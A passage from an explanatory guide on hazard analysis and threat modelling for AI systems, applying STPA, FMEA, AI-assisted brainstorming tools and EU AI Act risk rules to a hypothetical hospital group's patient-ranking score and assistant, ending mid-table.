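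Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three real projects and drew three control diagrams for each, covering different stages of development and use.

One project, at a hospital in the Netherlands, is a model meant to warn doctors of possible sepsis in premature babies before the doctors suspect it themselves. Rismani and colleagues found nine unsafe control actions in data collection, twelve in development and twelve in clinical use. They also found that the training data might include details that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. The model could then learn to recognise doctors' suspicions, which would make it useless as an early warning. The hospital group's records could contain a similar problem, such as a referral to a home nurse.

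The sepsis model's place in the diagram depends on hospital policy. Doctors go above the model if they may ignore its alarms, and below it if they have to act on them. The hospital group's coordinators formally have the final say, but they won't open most of the files below the cut-off, so for most patients the model belongs above them.

The sepsis analysis also found a hazard that would not appear in an audit of the model alone. Even if the model passes an accuracy test, a doctor might misread an alarm or trust it too much and make the wrong diagnosis. Frequent false alarms could also lead doctors to ignore a real one.

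The insulin controller, a Canadian research project, would adjust the doses given by an artificial pancreas. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and it makes dosing decisions without human involvement. Rismani and colleagues found 17 unsafe control actions in its operation, which amounted to giving too much or too little insulin. They also noted that, at the design stage, a developer might choose a reward that favoured quick drops in blood glucose over the patient's long-term health. Their analysis could include this choice because their diagram showed the developer as a controller.

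The image generator came from the 2023 study in which Rismani and colleagues used both methods on the same system. For data preparation, FMEA produced 22 failures and STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions. The matching totals mean little, because neither list was complete and the same person led both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have influenced the other. Both methods uncovered badly set filters, but only STPA showed that the responsible-AI team might pass its filtering requirements to the product team too late, which is the sort of problem FMEA tends to miss. The researchers recommend starting STPA before FMEA, because changing how the parts of a system work together is often harder than changing one part.

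Rismani, Dobbe and Moon used the three projects to develop a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). It keeps STPA's four steps but broadens the losses to include harms such as discrimination. It recommends listing at most ten losses and starting with a diagram of only three or four controllers and the things they control.

PHASE adds loss scenarios in which a system's abilities change after launch. For instance, the supplier of the hospital's assistant might replace its language model with a newer one that answers symptom questions the old one declined. Nothing would have broken, but the group would have tested its safeguards only on the old model. The group should therefore require advance notice of such changes and repeat its tests.

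The three projects show that people can apply STPA to very different kinds of machine learning, but not whether the method finds the hazards that matter most. Doctors weren't yet using the sepsis warning in their decisions and the insulin controller was still research, so there were no real accidents to compare with the hazards listed.

### Time and expertise

In the summer of 2022, for their earlier study, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewers spent about five minutes introducing each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA.

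The interviewees liked the structure of both methods, and many liked that STPA starts with the people who could be harmed. They doubted that their companies would adopt either. One product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Product teams earned recognition for launches, which a risk analysis could delay. STPA looked harder to introduce because many interviewees already knew something like FMEA. They wanted evidence that STPA worked before they tried it. These were first impressions, mostly from people at large technology companies, but the worry about delays is reasonable.

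The analysis takes less time than the interviewees might have expected. In the image-generator study, each method took the lead author 10 to 12 hours per stage. At that rate, three STPA diagrams for the hospital's score would take about a working week. Gathering the information would take longer, since that study also drew on interviews with eight developers and evaluators and workshops with 15 artists.

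*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends a narrow pilot to learn what resources STPA requires and what it finds, and estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn enough about the method within a few weeks. A hospital may have such a person in its patient-safety office, but a small software company probably doesn't.

A language model can reduce the work much further. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to help run a modified STPA on a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 types of stakeholders, from hikers to local businesses, and 145 losses. They derived 1,159 hazards from those losses, which they then merged into 50 with the model's help.

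Deriving the hazards from the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars, not counting the rest of the analysis or the researchers' own time. Producing a long list is therefore almost free now, but reading all 1,159 hazards would take more than 19 hours at a minute each.

The price isn't evidence of the list's quality. Hong and colleagues didn't compare the list with one made by safety experts, so nobody knows what it missed, and they admit that some of the harms were far-fetched. They designed protections against only three of the 50 hazards: poor personalisation, the lack of a dashboard for monitoring the app, and users' inability to withdraw consent. They designed none against the app recommending trails in dangerous conditions, a hazard on the list that most hikers would probably have put first.

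The later steps were more convincing. Hong and colleagues had planned a monitoring dashboard, but the analysis showed that nothing ensured anyone would look at it, or keep looking after too many false alarms. They added automatic alerts, a procedure for reducing false alarms and a monthly check-in with the operator.

Tetteh and colleagues warn that language models used for STPA may cite safety standards that don't exist or write constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Their tool creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of error, and the model has to fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

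This guarantees a complete form, but any errors or omissions in the diagram carry over to the form. If the hospital group's diagram left out the nurses' separate notes, a team could fill in every blank and still not discover why the coordinator ended the woman's place.

### Harms that people disagree about

Everyone agrees that an aircraft shouldn't crash, but there is much less agreement about what counts as harm from an AI system. Some of the people Rismani and colleagues interviewed thought of harm to users or marginalised groups, while others thought of breaches of company principles or human rights.

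In STPA this disagreement affects the whole analysis, because analysts derive the hazards from the list of losses. If the hospital group left out L2, no later step would lead it to ask about remote districts. The finance office might also want to list overspending as a loss, which few patients would put first.

PHASE responds that writing the losses down first makes an omission visible, so people can challenge it. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that this can't force an analyst to be thorough. They suggest having several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their results. That should help catch forgotten losses, but it won't resolve disagreements about values.

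Neither method can determine whether a system should exist. The interview study gives the example of software that classifies people by gender. FMEA or STPA might make it slightly safer, but wouldn't address the objection that the task shouldn't be automated at all. Likewise, an analysis of the hospital's score could improve the reviews without showing that a score is fairer than a lottery among patients in need.

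STPA's language of control also fits some relationships poorly. A daughter who looks after her father and argues with the nurse about his treatment doesn't exactly control anyone, but she may affect his safety more than the manager does. Rismani and colleagues concede that STPA captures shared decisions and social influence badly. The group should include relatives in the diagram anyway and describe their part in prose.

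### Boundaries drawn too narrowly

A team can miss the cause of a hazard if it draws the boundary of its analysis too narrowly. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems that learn, many of them self-driving vehicles. In 29 of them, the analysts modelled only the system's operation, leaving out data collection and training. In all 31, they treated the learned model as a single component and did not look inside it.

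An analysis like that would cover how coordinators use the hospital's ranking, but would not examine the choice to predict cost. STPA would then fail to show that the objective is wrong, for much the same reason as STRIDE.

Qi and colleagues propose DeepSTPA, which extends STPA to cover the developers' work and the layers inside the model. They tried it on an automatic emergency brake trained by reinforcement learning. One unsafe action they identified was a developer designing a reward that left out secondary goals the brake should also meet. An analysis of the brake's operation alone could not have identified that action. They rated their own analysis as comprehensive and an earlier STPA of emergency braking as partial, but they also rated DeepSTPA as more complex and more costly.

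The hospital group has no model to inspect yet, but it can add its own project team to the diagram. The team's control action is choosing what the model predicts, and this action is unsafe if the team chooses cost when some very ill patients have cost little. In a likely loss scenario, the billing office supplies the cost figures and no nurse tells the team whether the expensive patients were the ones who needed help. Having nurses assess a sample of patients would provide that feedback.

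Wider analysis boundaries create more work. Hong and colleagues deliberately set theirs wider than usual, which is partly why they identified more than a thousand hazards. Some interviewees wondered how anyone could draw a control diagram for ecological harm. PHASE recommends including only what the designers have some control over, and using several small, connected diagrams instead of one large one.

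Under that rule, the hospital group leaves the distance between a remote village and the nearest clinic out of its diagram because it can't change that distance, but it includes how the score treats a patient who misses appointments because of it.

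## Who should take part, and whether AI tools help them find more

The hospital group could use STPA to discover that nurses' notes never reach the coordinators, but only if someone who knows about the notes helps draw the diagram. Misuse cases and FMEA tables depend just as much on the people who fill them in. The group therefore has to choose those people carefully and decide whether an AI tool could supply ideas they lack.

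### What different people see and miss

Developers tend to start from the technology. In *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers, thought aloud while listing harms an email summariser might cause. Most began with ways the feature could fail, such as a wrong summary or insecure data storage. They found it hardest to imagine how different people would use such features. One participant admitted they had thought only from an American point of view and had not considered that a government might use the tool to monitor phones.

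Without help, the hospital group's developers would probably think of missing records and inaccurate scores. Its security staff would think of a stranger logging in as a patient, but their checklists wouldn't help them think of a patient going without a nurse.

Nurses and coordinators know what the records leave out, such as which patients say they are fine when they aren't. But a home nurse mostly meets patients who already have a place, and may never have met those who need one most.

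Patients and relatives know what happens between appointments. A man with dementia may throw away the letter that offers him a nurse, and his daughter is much more likely to foresee this than anyone at the hospital. But she can't tell why he ranked where he did, and his difficulties may be very different from those of a patient who lives alone.

### What stops teams from doing the work

In *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 academic computer scientists, nine of whom had released a system to the public. The interviewees generally thought it important to consider the unintended consequences of their research, but rarely did so. They had no set procedure for it, and academia rewarded them for publishing quickly.

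Companies seem to have made some progress on responsible AI. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. Awareness has grown and the work has become more routine, but practitioners still lack training, support from their organisations and tools that suit their product. They also struggle to involve outsiders meaningfully. Of the studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so researchers know much more about the obstacles than about what would help.

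Better tools help only if people use them. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) draws on interviews with 12 practitioners who wanted to measure harms such as stereotyping. Practical and institutional barriers sometimes kept them from using instruments that would have met their needs.

Some of these barriers are about blame and rank. In *Privy*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 24 people who work on AI products. One expected a boss to reply that privacy wasn't the first priority. Another said developers wouldn't show their leaders a report revealing what they had missed, for fear of getting into trouble. A third felt no responsibility for problems that other teams hadn't raised.

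The work can also be unpleasant. Some people who tried Farsight felt anxious about long lists of harms they could not prevent. The hospital's managers could make the work easier by asking for the list themselves, giving staff paid time to write it, and promising not to blame anyone for what is on it.

### Tools for one person at a desk

Farsight works inside the program where a developer writes instructions for a language model. It compares the instructions with more than 3,000 news reports of AI failures and displays a warning if it finds similar ones. A side panel shows the similar reports and some possible uses of the product, including misuse. The developer can then build a tree that branches from uses to the people affected and the harms they might suffer. A language model suggests entries, which the developer can edit or delete.

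To test the tool, the researchers divided the 42 employees into three groups of 14. One group used Farsight, another used a version without the tree, and the third used a written guide that combined Microsoft's advice with a published list of harms. Everyone listed harms without help for one product before using the tool or guide, and for a similar product afterwards. On average, people who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms the second time, those who had used the version without the tree listed 3.00 more, and those who had used the guide listed 0.14 fewer.

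In the experiment, lists that people made with the tools also contained about four more harms than lists made with the guide. This difference overstates the tools' benefit, because it includes harms that the language model wrote and the participant only chose to keep. The gain in unaided lists is better evidence that people had learned something.

Seven raters judged the extra harms no more likely or severe than the others, but they hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. The three who rated the harm to a journalist's reputation from a wrong summary gave it 1, 3 and 4 out of 4 for severity. With ratings this noisy, the study could easily have missed a real difference in quality.

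Privy is a similar tool for privacy. The user describes a product idea, lists its uses, works out what data and abilities it needs, and then looks for privacy risks and ways to reduce them. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, 12 people used a version in which GPT-4.1 offered suggestions, and another 12 followed the same steps on a worksheet. Everyone had to choose three risks, so the study measured how good the results were, not how many risks people found. Thirteen privacy experts rated the results from 1 to 6 without knowing which version had produced them.

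| Experts' average rating | With AI | Worksheet |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant to the product | 5.09 | 4.06 |
| The risk could do serious harm | 5.46 | 4.49 |
| The plan would deal with the risk | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| The plan is practical | 4.42 | 3.42 |

Participants found the two versions about equally useful, so a team with only a worksheet may not realise that its assessment is weaker. But some participants copied the suggestions unchanged, so the experts were partly grading GPT-4.1's work. This hardly matters if a team only needs a good document, but it matters more if its members have to understand the dangers well enough to notice them later. The study didn't test what people could do afterwards without the tool.

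### Teams with and without AI

Most threat modelling happens in groups, where people also have to listen to one another. For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops with 54 researchers, students and people from companies. Six teams discussed a chatbot companion that offers emotional support, and four discussed a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. Half the teams in each set had an AI tool that gave hints, refined ideas, grouped notes and found related incidents when asked. Outside raters scored every benefit, risk and countermeasure. The table gives the results for risks.

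| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Plausibility (1 to 5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Severity (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Specific to this use (1 to 3) | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
| Novelty (1 to 3) | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.70 |

For the chatbot, the risks the AI teams found were significantly more plausible and more severe. For the kidney system, their risks were better only in being more specific to that use, and their countermeasures scored slightly higher for effectiveness. Govers and colleagues suggest that the tool amplifies the expertise a team already has. Few people know enough about transplants to make much use of a suggestion about them, whereas anyone can judge one about a chatbot companion.

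That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. Only two teams discussed the kidney system with the tool, and only two without it. The raters worked in law or AI engineering, so they might not have recognised a risk that a transplant surgeon would have thought important. The hospital's assistant resembles the chatbot and its score resembles the kidney system, so the group should expect an AI tool to help less with the score than with the assistant. Nurses might benefit more from the tool than these participants did, but nobody has tested that.

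In the chatbot workshops, participants with AI were also less anxious about the product, more confident that they could assess its risks and more willing to recommend it to a friend. Govers and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it could equally be a warning, because these teams had just listed more risks than the others, and more severe ones. A hospital manager who feels better about the score after a risk session should be able to name a risk that has been reduced.

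### Simulated stakeholders

Another kind of tool has a language model play the people whom a system might affect. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, describe one that would work roughly like this for the hospital's score:

1. The tool starts with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, user and regulator. A language model plays each role and names others who affect the system or feel its effects. A coordinator might name home nurses.
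2. Each new role names more, so the nurse might name relatives, and a relative might name an employer who has to grant time off. The tool merges near-duplicates and stops when no new roles appear or it reaches a set limit.
3. The tool links each role to those it named. In the arrangement that worked best, roles form close clusters with a few links between them.
4. The model, playing each role in turn, lists risks after reading those from the roles that link to it.
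5. The tool ranks the risks by who raised them. One ranking favours roles that lie on many of the shortest paths between other roles, because they connect groups that otherwise have little contact.

In a trial on a chatbot companion, the simulated product manager raised the concern that the chatbot might not work with existing infrastructure. The simulated parent, who connected family life with schools and technology, raised the concern that a child might rely on the chatbot instead of making friends. Raters found the parent's concern much more novel, although researchers had already written about it.

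The tool's developers then tested whether its output helps people. They recruited 40 young, frequent chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, and split them into 11 teams. Five teams first read a list of risks that AI practitioners had thought of, and six read an equally long list from the tool. All the teams then started with the chatbot and asked what would happen next, and what would follow from that.

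| Average number of risks per team | Started from the tool's list | Started from practitioners' list |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second step | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| Third step | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Total | 21.1 | 15.6 |

The teams with the practitioners' list found more risks only in privacy and security, where they averaged 1.5 against 1.0 for the teams with the tool's list. The list people read first evidently influences what they write. The researchers counted and sorted these risks but didn't have anyone rate them. No team started from a blank page or from a list written by other chatbot users, so the experiment shows that the tool's list was a better starting point than the practitioners' list, but not that a team needs a starting list.

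The case for simulation is mainly practical. Recruiting patients, carers and clinicians is slow, and participants in a workshop that starts from nothing may spend an hour on problems everybody already knows. A simulation costs little and may reveal a role that nobody thought to invite. Zhou and colleagues point out that a simulation can also give organisers a reason to pay to recruit a particular kind of person.

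The case against simulating patients is that an organisation which finds recruitment slow may never consult real ones. A language model may produce a stereotype of a poor or disabled patient, and nobody will correct it if no such patients are present. In the trial on the chatbot companion, 136 of the 244 risks practitioners identified matched nothing from any of the AI systems tested. Part of the reason for consulting real patients is also that they can refuse to take part, complain to a newspaper or hold the hospital to a promise, which a simulated patient can't do.

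Zhou and colleagues accept much of this. They present the tool as preparation for work with real people, and say that nobody should give its output to auditors or regulators in place of evidence from real stakeholders. That seems right, but the warning works only if whoever pays for the workshop follows it. The hospital group could use a simulation to decide whom to invite, and record in its risk file which concerns came from real people.

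### Finding past incidents that resemble the product

Incident records can't replace participants either, but they describe real events. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that ranks 2,034 past AI incidents by their similarity to a planned product. The tool compares eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the number of people served, and also factors in how similar the descriptions are. It can find relevant incidents in other industries. For a digital wallet, it chose a case in which chatbot users could see one another's private conversations.

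GPT-4o rated this ranking above one based on wording alone in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). But the researchers had trained the ranking on GPT-4o's own relevance scores, so the two probably share some errors. One of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of a sample of 50 comparisons, which supports the result a little. In a separate study, 21 people rated their own risk plans more highly after using the tool. That study had no control group, and they might have improved their plans just by working on them for longer.

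An afternoon's search of the collection would be worthwhile for the hospital group even if it turned up only the naviHealth incident. The company used AI to deny insurance cover for care after a hospital stay, reportedly even to patients who still needed it.

### What the experiments measured

None of these experiments followed a product into use, so they can't show whether the people with AI tools would have prevented more harm. The number of harms listed is a particularly poor measure of this, because "the nurse comes late", "the patient waits" and "the daughter misses work" count as three harms, while "the score predicts cost instead of need" counts as one. Long lists also take time to read, as the automated STPA of a trail app showed.

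Novelty is also a flawed measure, since a harm may seem novel because it is far-fetched. The worst danger in the hospital's proposal isn't novel, as researchers described the same mistake in 2019. In the trial of the simulated stakeholders, the researchers scored only the risks suggested by the tool that matched something practitioners had already thought of, so the scores don't cover ideas that only the tool had.

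Expert ratings, as in the Privy study, come closer to what a team wants to know, but the experts are still imagining the future. A more convincing test would give teams the original plans for a system that later did harm, without telling them what happened, and count how many teams foresaw the harm. The harm would need to have become known after the tool's language model was trained, or the model might repeat it from its training data.

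### A session for the hospital's score

The patients whom the score is most likely to miss can't easily reach a clinic or a workshop, so a nurse should visit or phone some of them beforehand. The session could have seven participants: a home nurse, a coordinator, a data scientist, a security engineer, two patients and a family carer. In a larger group, people spend too long waiting to speak. The hospital should pay the patients and the carer for their time, and find a facilitator from outside the project.

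| When | What happens | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before | The project lead lists everyone the score could affect and sends invitations | Suggests roles missing from the list |
| One week before | A nurse asks five patients who seldom reach a clinic what could go wrong for them | None |
| Start | The facilitator reads out the purpose statement and the five patients' answers | None |
| After 15 minutes | Everyone writes down their worries in silence | None |
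| After 30 minutes | Patients and the relative speak first, then staff, and the group asks of each worry what would happen next | None |
| After 80 minutes | Break | None |
| After 90 minutes | The group looks for gaps | Gives hints and finds similar incidents |
| After 115 minutes | The group puts related threats together and checks that no unusual one has disappeared | Proposes groupings |
| After 135 minutes | A senior manager joins, hears the list, and names someone to look into each threat by a set date | None |

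It's unclear when to bring in the tool, because no study has directly compared using it at the start with using it later. The chatbot users did well with an AI list at the start, but participants in the workshops by Govers and colleagues wanted to think of their own ideas first, and found an early version, which interrupted them, patronising. For the score, it seems better to wait, because nurses and patients are there for what they know, and an early list might steer them away from it. But the group shouldn't leave the tool until the very end, since one participant noticed that people became less critical of it when time was short.

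Writing in silence helps people who dislike speaking in front of experts. The manager arrives late so that a nurse can first describe what goes wrong on the wards without the manager listening. The manager still attends because a list that no manager has seen is easy to ignore. The facilitator should put the AI tool's suggestions on notes of a different colour and remove any nobody in the room can explain.

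The tool needs the full purpose statement, because language models that get only a bare description often choose the wrong prediction target. It doesn't need the five patients' answers, which contain private health details and would go to an outside company.

The assistant needs its own session, with a pharmacist and at least one patient who finds typing difficult. The tool will probably be more useful in that session. The group could test this by running two small sessions, one with the tool and one without, and having the same nurses judge both lists of threats.

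## Ranking the threats and deciding whether to build

Through its diagrams, misuse cases and workshops, the hospital group has listed dozens of threats, and it can't work on them all at once. It has to decide which to deal with first, which to accept, and whether to stop the project because of the remaining risk.

### Severity times likelihood

Teams usually rank threats by multiplying the severity of the harm by its likelihood. This works well when the figures are reliable. If a fault in the score would wrongly deny a place to one patient in 1,000, and the score ranks 5,000 patients, the group can expect five such mistakes in each ranking.

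Before a system exists, a team has few figures like these. The hospital group can count how many chronically ill patients live more than an hour from a clinic. It can borrow a rate from a similar system, such as how often staff pad diagnoses when an insurer pays by diagnosis. But it can only guess how often the assistant would reassure someone having a heart attack. All three look equally reliable on a five-point scale, so the group should write "counted", "borrowed" or "guessed" beside each likelihood.

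Rare failures remain hard to measure even after the developers have built something. If each test conversation has a chance p of failing, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, the group needs enough clean tests to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 conversations with no failures, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million.

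FMEA adds difficulty of detection to severity and frequency. The team ranks each failure from 1 to 10 on all three, then multiplies the ranks to get a risk priority number. Suppose a software update could disable the assistant's emergency message. Somebody could die (10), but the developers think it very unlikely (1) and a daily test would almost certainly catch it (2), so the number is 10 × 1 × 2 = 20. The assistant might also give the wrong opening hours for a clinic. The patient wastes a journey (4), it happens now and then (5), and staff may not hear about it (4), so the number is 4 × 5 × 4 = 80, and a team working down the list would fix the opening hours before the emergency message.

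The ranks show only which failure is worse or more frequent, not by how much, so their product has no clear meaning. If each step up the severity scale meant ten times as much harm, and each step up the frequency scale meant ten times as many failures, the disabled message would be a million times as bad as the wrong opening hours and 10,000 times as rare. It would therefore do 100 times as much harm on average, yet multiplying just these two ranks gives 10 for the message and 20 for the opening hours. The full product is also very sensitive to guesswork. If the developers had guessed 4 instead of 1 for how often an update disables the message, the two failures would have tied at 80.

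### Letting severity set the order

For systems that operate on a massive scale, Microsoft's February 2026 guidance recommends ranking threats by impact alone instead of multiplying impact by likelihood. Likelihood is then used to choose the kind of response. People may be able to review and escalate a rare but severe failure, while a frequent one needs automatic controls. The guidance calls for a planned response to every threat, however unlikely it seems.

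The main reason is that people misjudge small probabilities at large scale. A failure that happens once in a million interactions would occur 5,000 times a day in a system with five billion daily interactions. Microsoft warns that a low likelihood creates false comfort and pressure to dismiss a severe risk. Multiplication itself isn't to blame, because a team that multiplied by the number of interactions would get the right answer.

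The hospital's assistant is much smaller. If it answered 200 questions a day, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about once in 14 years. The argument from scale therefore applies more to the supplier, whose model may serve thousands of organisations. The hospital group's reason to rank by severity is that most of its likelihood estimates are guesses.

However, a team that ranks by severity can, with some imagination, connect almost any function to a death. A small team could then spend months on remote dangers while thousands of patients put up with a frequent, lesser harm. The team can limit this by requiring a plausible sequence of events for each severe threat, like the loss scenarios in STPA, and by counting how many people a lesser harm would affect.

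Severity may be no easier to agree on than likelihood. Raters in the Farsight study barely agreed about either, and agreed slightly less about severity. The group should define its levels in plain words before anyone scores a threat, because "someone could die or suffer lasting injury" leaves less room for argument than "4 out of 5".

Human review also doesn't suit every rare, severe failure. A patient with chest pain can't wait for a nurse to read the conversation the next day, so the response to a threat has to depend on how fast the harm happens as well as how often.

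### What the AI Act requires

A ranking shows where to start but not when a risk is low enough to accept. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, which probably include the score, to decide whether the risks are acceptable. Under the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the residual risk, meaning what remains after the planned protections, must be acceptable both for each hazard and overall.

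Article 9 lists three kinds of measure. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, they must add controls for risks that they can't eliminate. They must also give the organisations using the system information and, where appropriate, training. *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, argues that the article doesn't prioritise them. That seems only partly right, because the controls are for risks that design couldn't eliminate, which implies that design comes first.

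Under the draft standard prEN 18228, as VDE describes it, the provider starts with an inherently safe design, then adds protective measures, and relies on instructions and training only as a last resort. For example, the group could give managers no scores at all, log every export of the scores, or tell managers not to misuse them. Telling managers not to misuse the scores is the cheapest option, but it would do the least to stop a manager who is short of money.

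The draft lets providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. But it defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm, so the hospital group needs to estimate how likely each threat is as well as how severe the harm would be. CEN-CENELEC also excludes risks to the organisation, so a lawsuit against the hospital belongs on a separate list. The process covers a system's whole life from conception onwards, so it can begin when the system is only a two-page proposal.

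How strict the criteria must be is debatable. Teichmann notes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act sets no numeric limits for harms such as bias or intrusions on privacy, and interprets it using the safety-regulation principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a provider keeps reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit, and doesn't deploy the system if the remaining risk is still unacceptable.

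The Act's own phrase, "as far as technically feasible", doesn't mention cost, and taken literally it requires more. While lawmakers were negotiating, *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the European Commission's original test unworkable and argued for amendments that would take reasonableness, costs and benefits into account. The proposal had required "any" residual risk to be acceptable. The final text refers to the "relevant" residual risk, which is milder, but the paragraph on acceptability still doesn't mention benefits.

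The standard won't settle this soon. CEN-CENELEC sent the draft to its national members for comment in May 2026, and Germany's public consultation on it closed on 11 November. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue gives a publication date of 30 March 2027, but that date could slip. A related draft on quality management failed its first vote in early 2026 after attracting 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The quality management standard came out in October.

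The process could also go faster than usual. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft that does well at the comment stage can skip the final vote, leaving the comments for the next version. The European Parliament explains that, even after a standard is published, providers that follow it get a legal presumption of compliance only once the EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal. The hospital group can use the draft's process now, but it can't claim that doing so satisfies the law.

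### Setting the hospital's own limits

Neither the Act nor the draft gives a number, so the group has to choose its own. For the score, it might require that patients in remote or poor districts get places at least 90% as often as other patients, comparing only those whom nurses judge to need the most help. For the assistant, it might require that the emergency number appear in every one of 3,000 test conversations about emergency symptoms. People could reasonably dispute both figures, but they can do so before the results arrive. A team that sets its limits after a year of work will be tempted to accept whatever it has achieved.

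The group also has to consider the risks together. If ten independent threats each have a 1% chance of seriously harming somebody in a given year, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one does (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Some patients may face several threats at once. A man who lives far from a clinic has a sparse medical record and few test results to support his diagnoses, and he may have trouble typing to the assistant. Each threat might look tolerable when averaged over all patients, while together they leave him worse off than he is now.

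### The choices still open

At the problem-definition stage, the group can still change the score's purpose. They could use it to choose which patients a nurse phones, instead of who gets a nurse for a year. A patient the score missed would then lose only a phone call, and the coordinators could keep allocating places based on doctors' letters and what the nurses heard.

The hospital group can change its target before the score affects anyone. Obermeyer and colleagues worked out a better target with the manufacturer of the American cost algorithm, but by then the old version was already in use to select patients.

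It can also limit who uses a system and what they can reach, for example by producing the list of 800 names instead of a score for every patient. Restricting the assistant to appointments, letters and reminders removes many of the conversations in which a wrong answer could kill someone.

Adding human review is often the easiest change to agree on, because it leaves the model as it was. But reviewing 800 files a month at ten minutes each would take coordinators about 133 hours, which is most of a full-time job. The group shouldn't count review as a protection unless it has budgeted for those hours and given the reviewers the authority to disagree.

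The last option is to not build the system. The team that hoped to find undiagnosed coeliac disease dropped its project because doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill. It could probably have discovered this before training a model by asking who had a test result and why.

Dropping a project also carries risk, because the existing arrangement may be worse. Suppose the doctors' letters miss 60 of the 400 patients who most need a nurse, and a new score would miss 40. The 60 are scattered across the region, but the 40 all live in two remote districts. Using the score would help more people overall but leave those two districts with all the missed patients. No formula can settle whether that is acceptable, so somebody has to decide and give reasons.

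The group shouldn't build the score, though, if it can't obtain a sound record of need, if a points formula does as well, or if the score fails the limits set in advance. It also shouldn't build the score if the only protection against a severe threat is that a busy person will notice it. Microsoft likewise advises teams to rethink a feature they can't defend without unacceptable harm, instead of accepting the risk by default.

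### Who decides and what to write down

The project lead shouldn't make this decision alone, because the lead's reputation may depend on a launch. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models offers a useful way to divide the work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that providers have to allocate: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Providers also have to give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money and information.

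The code is for companies that train large models, but a hospital can borrow the idea. Its board could oversee the risks, and the head of home nursing could own the risks of using the score. The patient-safety office could support the work and monitor what happens, and an auditor from outside the project could check that the protections exist. Only the board should be able to accept a risk of death, and it should hear from patients first.

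ETUC describes a guide from two human-rights organisations that treats an assessment of people's rights, with public disclosure and participation by affected people, as a milestone before deployment. A check just before deployment is late for finding a badly chosen target, so the hospital group could hold a first, shorter assessment now and repeat it before launch.

The written record needs enough detail for somebody who joins next year to challenge the decision. It should include:

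- the options the group considered, including not building, and why it rejected them
- the limits for acceptable risk, with the date on which the group set them
- each likelihood, marked as counted, borrowed or guessed
- each protection, with the name of the person who will put it in place
- the residual risks, who accepted them and who disagreed
- the assumptions that would change the decision if they proved false

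### When to look again

The group should also fix in advance which events reopen the analysis, because nobody will want to reopen it once the system is popular. A date alone isn't enough, as a great deal can change between annual reviews. For the hospital's systems, the list might be:

- somebody proposes a new use, such as licensing the score to another hospital
- the developers change the target, add a source of data or let the assistant do something new
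- the supplier replaces its language model
- the number of users or patients grows tenfold
- the number of nursing places changes by more than a tenth
- a patient comes to harm, or nearly does, in a way the analysis missed
- a similar system elsewhere causes harm
- a test or trial breaches one of the limits
- an assumption in the record proves false
- six months pass without any of these

Growth in use is easy to overlook because the system itself hasn't changed. If the assistant went from 200 questions a day to 2,000, a failure that had occurred once a year would occur nearly once a month. The number of places matters because the harm of a low rank depends on it. If the number fell from 400 to 300, someone mistakenly ranked 350th would no longer get a nurse.

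For each event, the record should name who can pause the system while the group reassesses it. If the supplier replaces its model on a Friday evening, the person on duty needs the authority to switch the assistant off without calling a meeting.

### The hospital group's decision

The group ranks its threats by the worst harm that could plausibly follow. Within each level, it puts first the decisions on which most later work depends. Eight of the entries look like this:

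| Rank | Threat | Worst plausible harm | Likelihood | Response |
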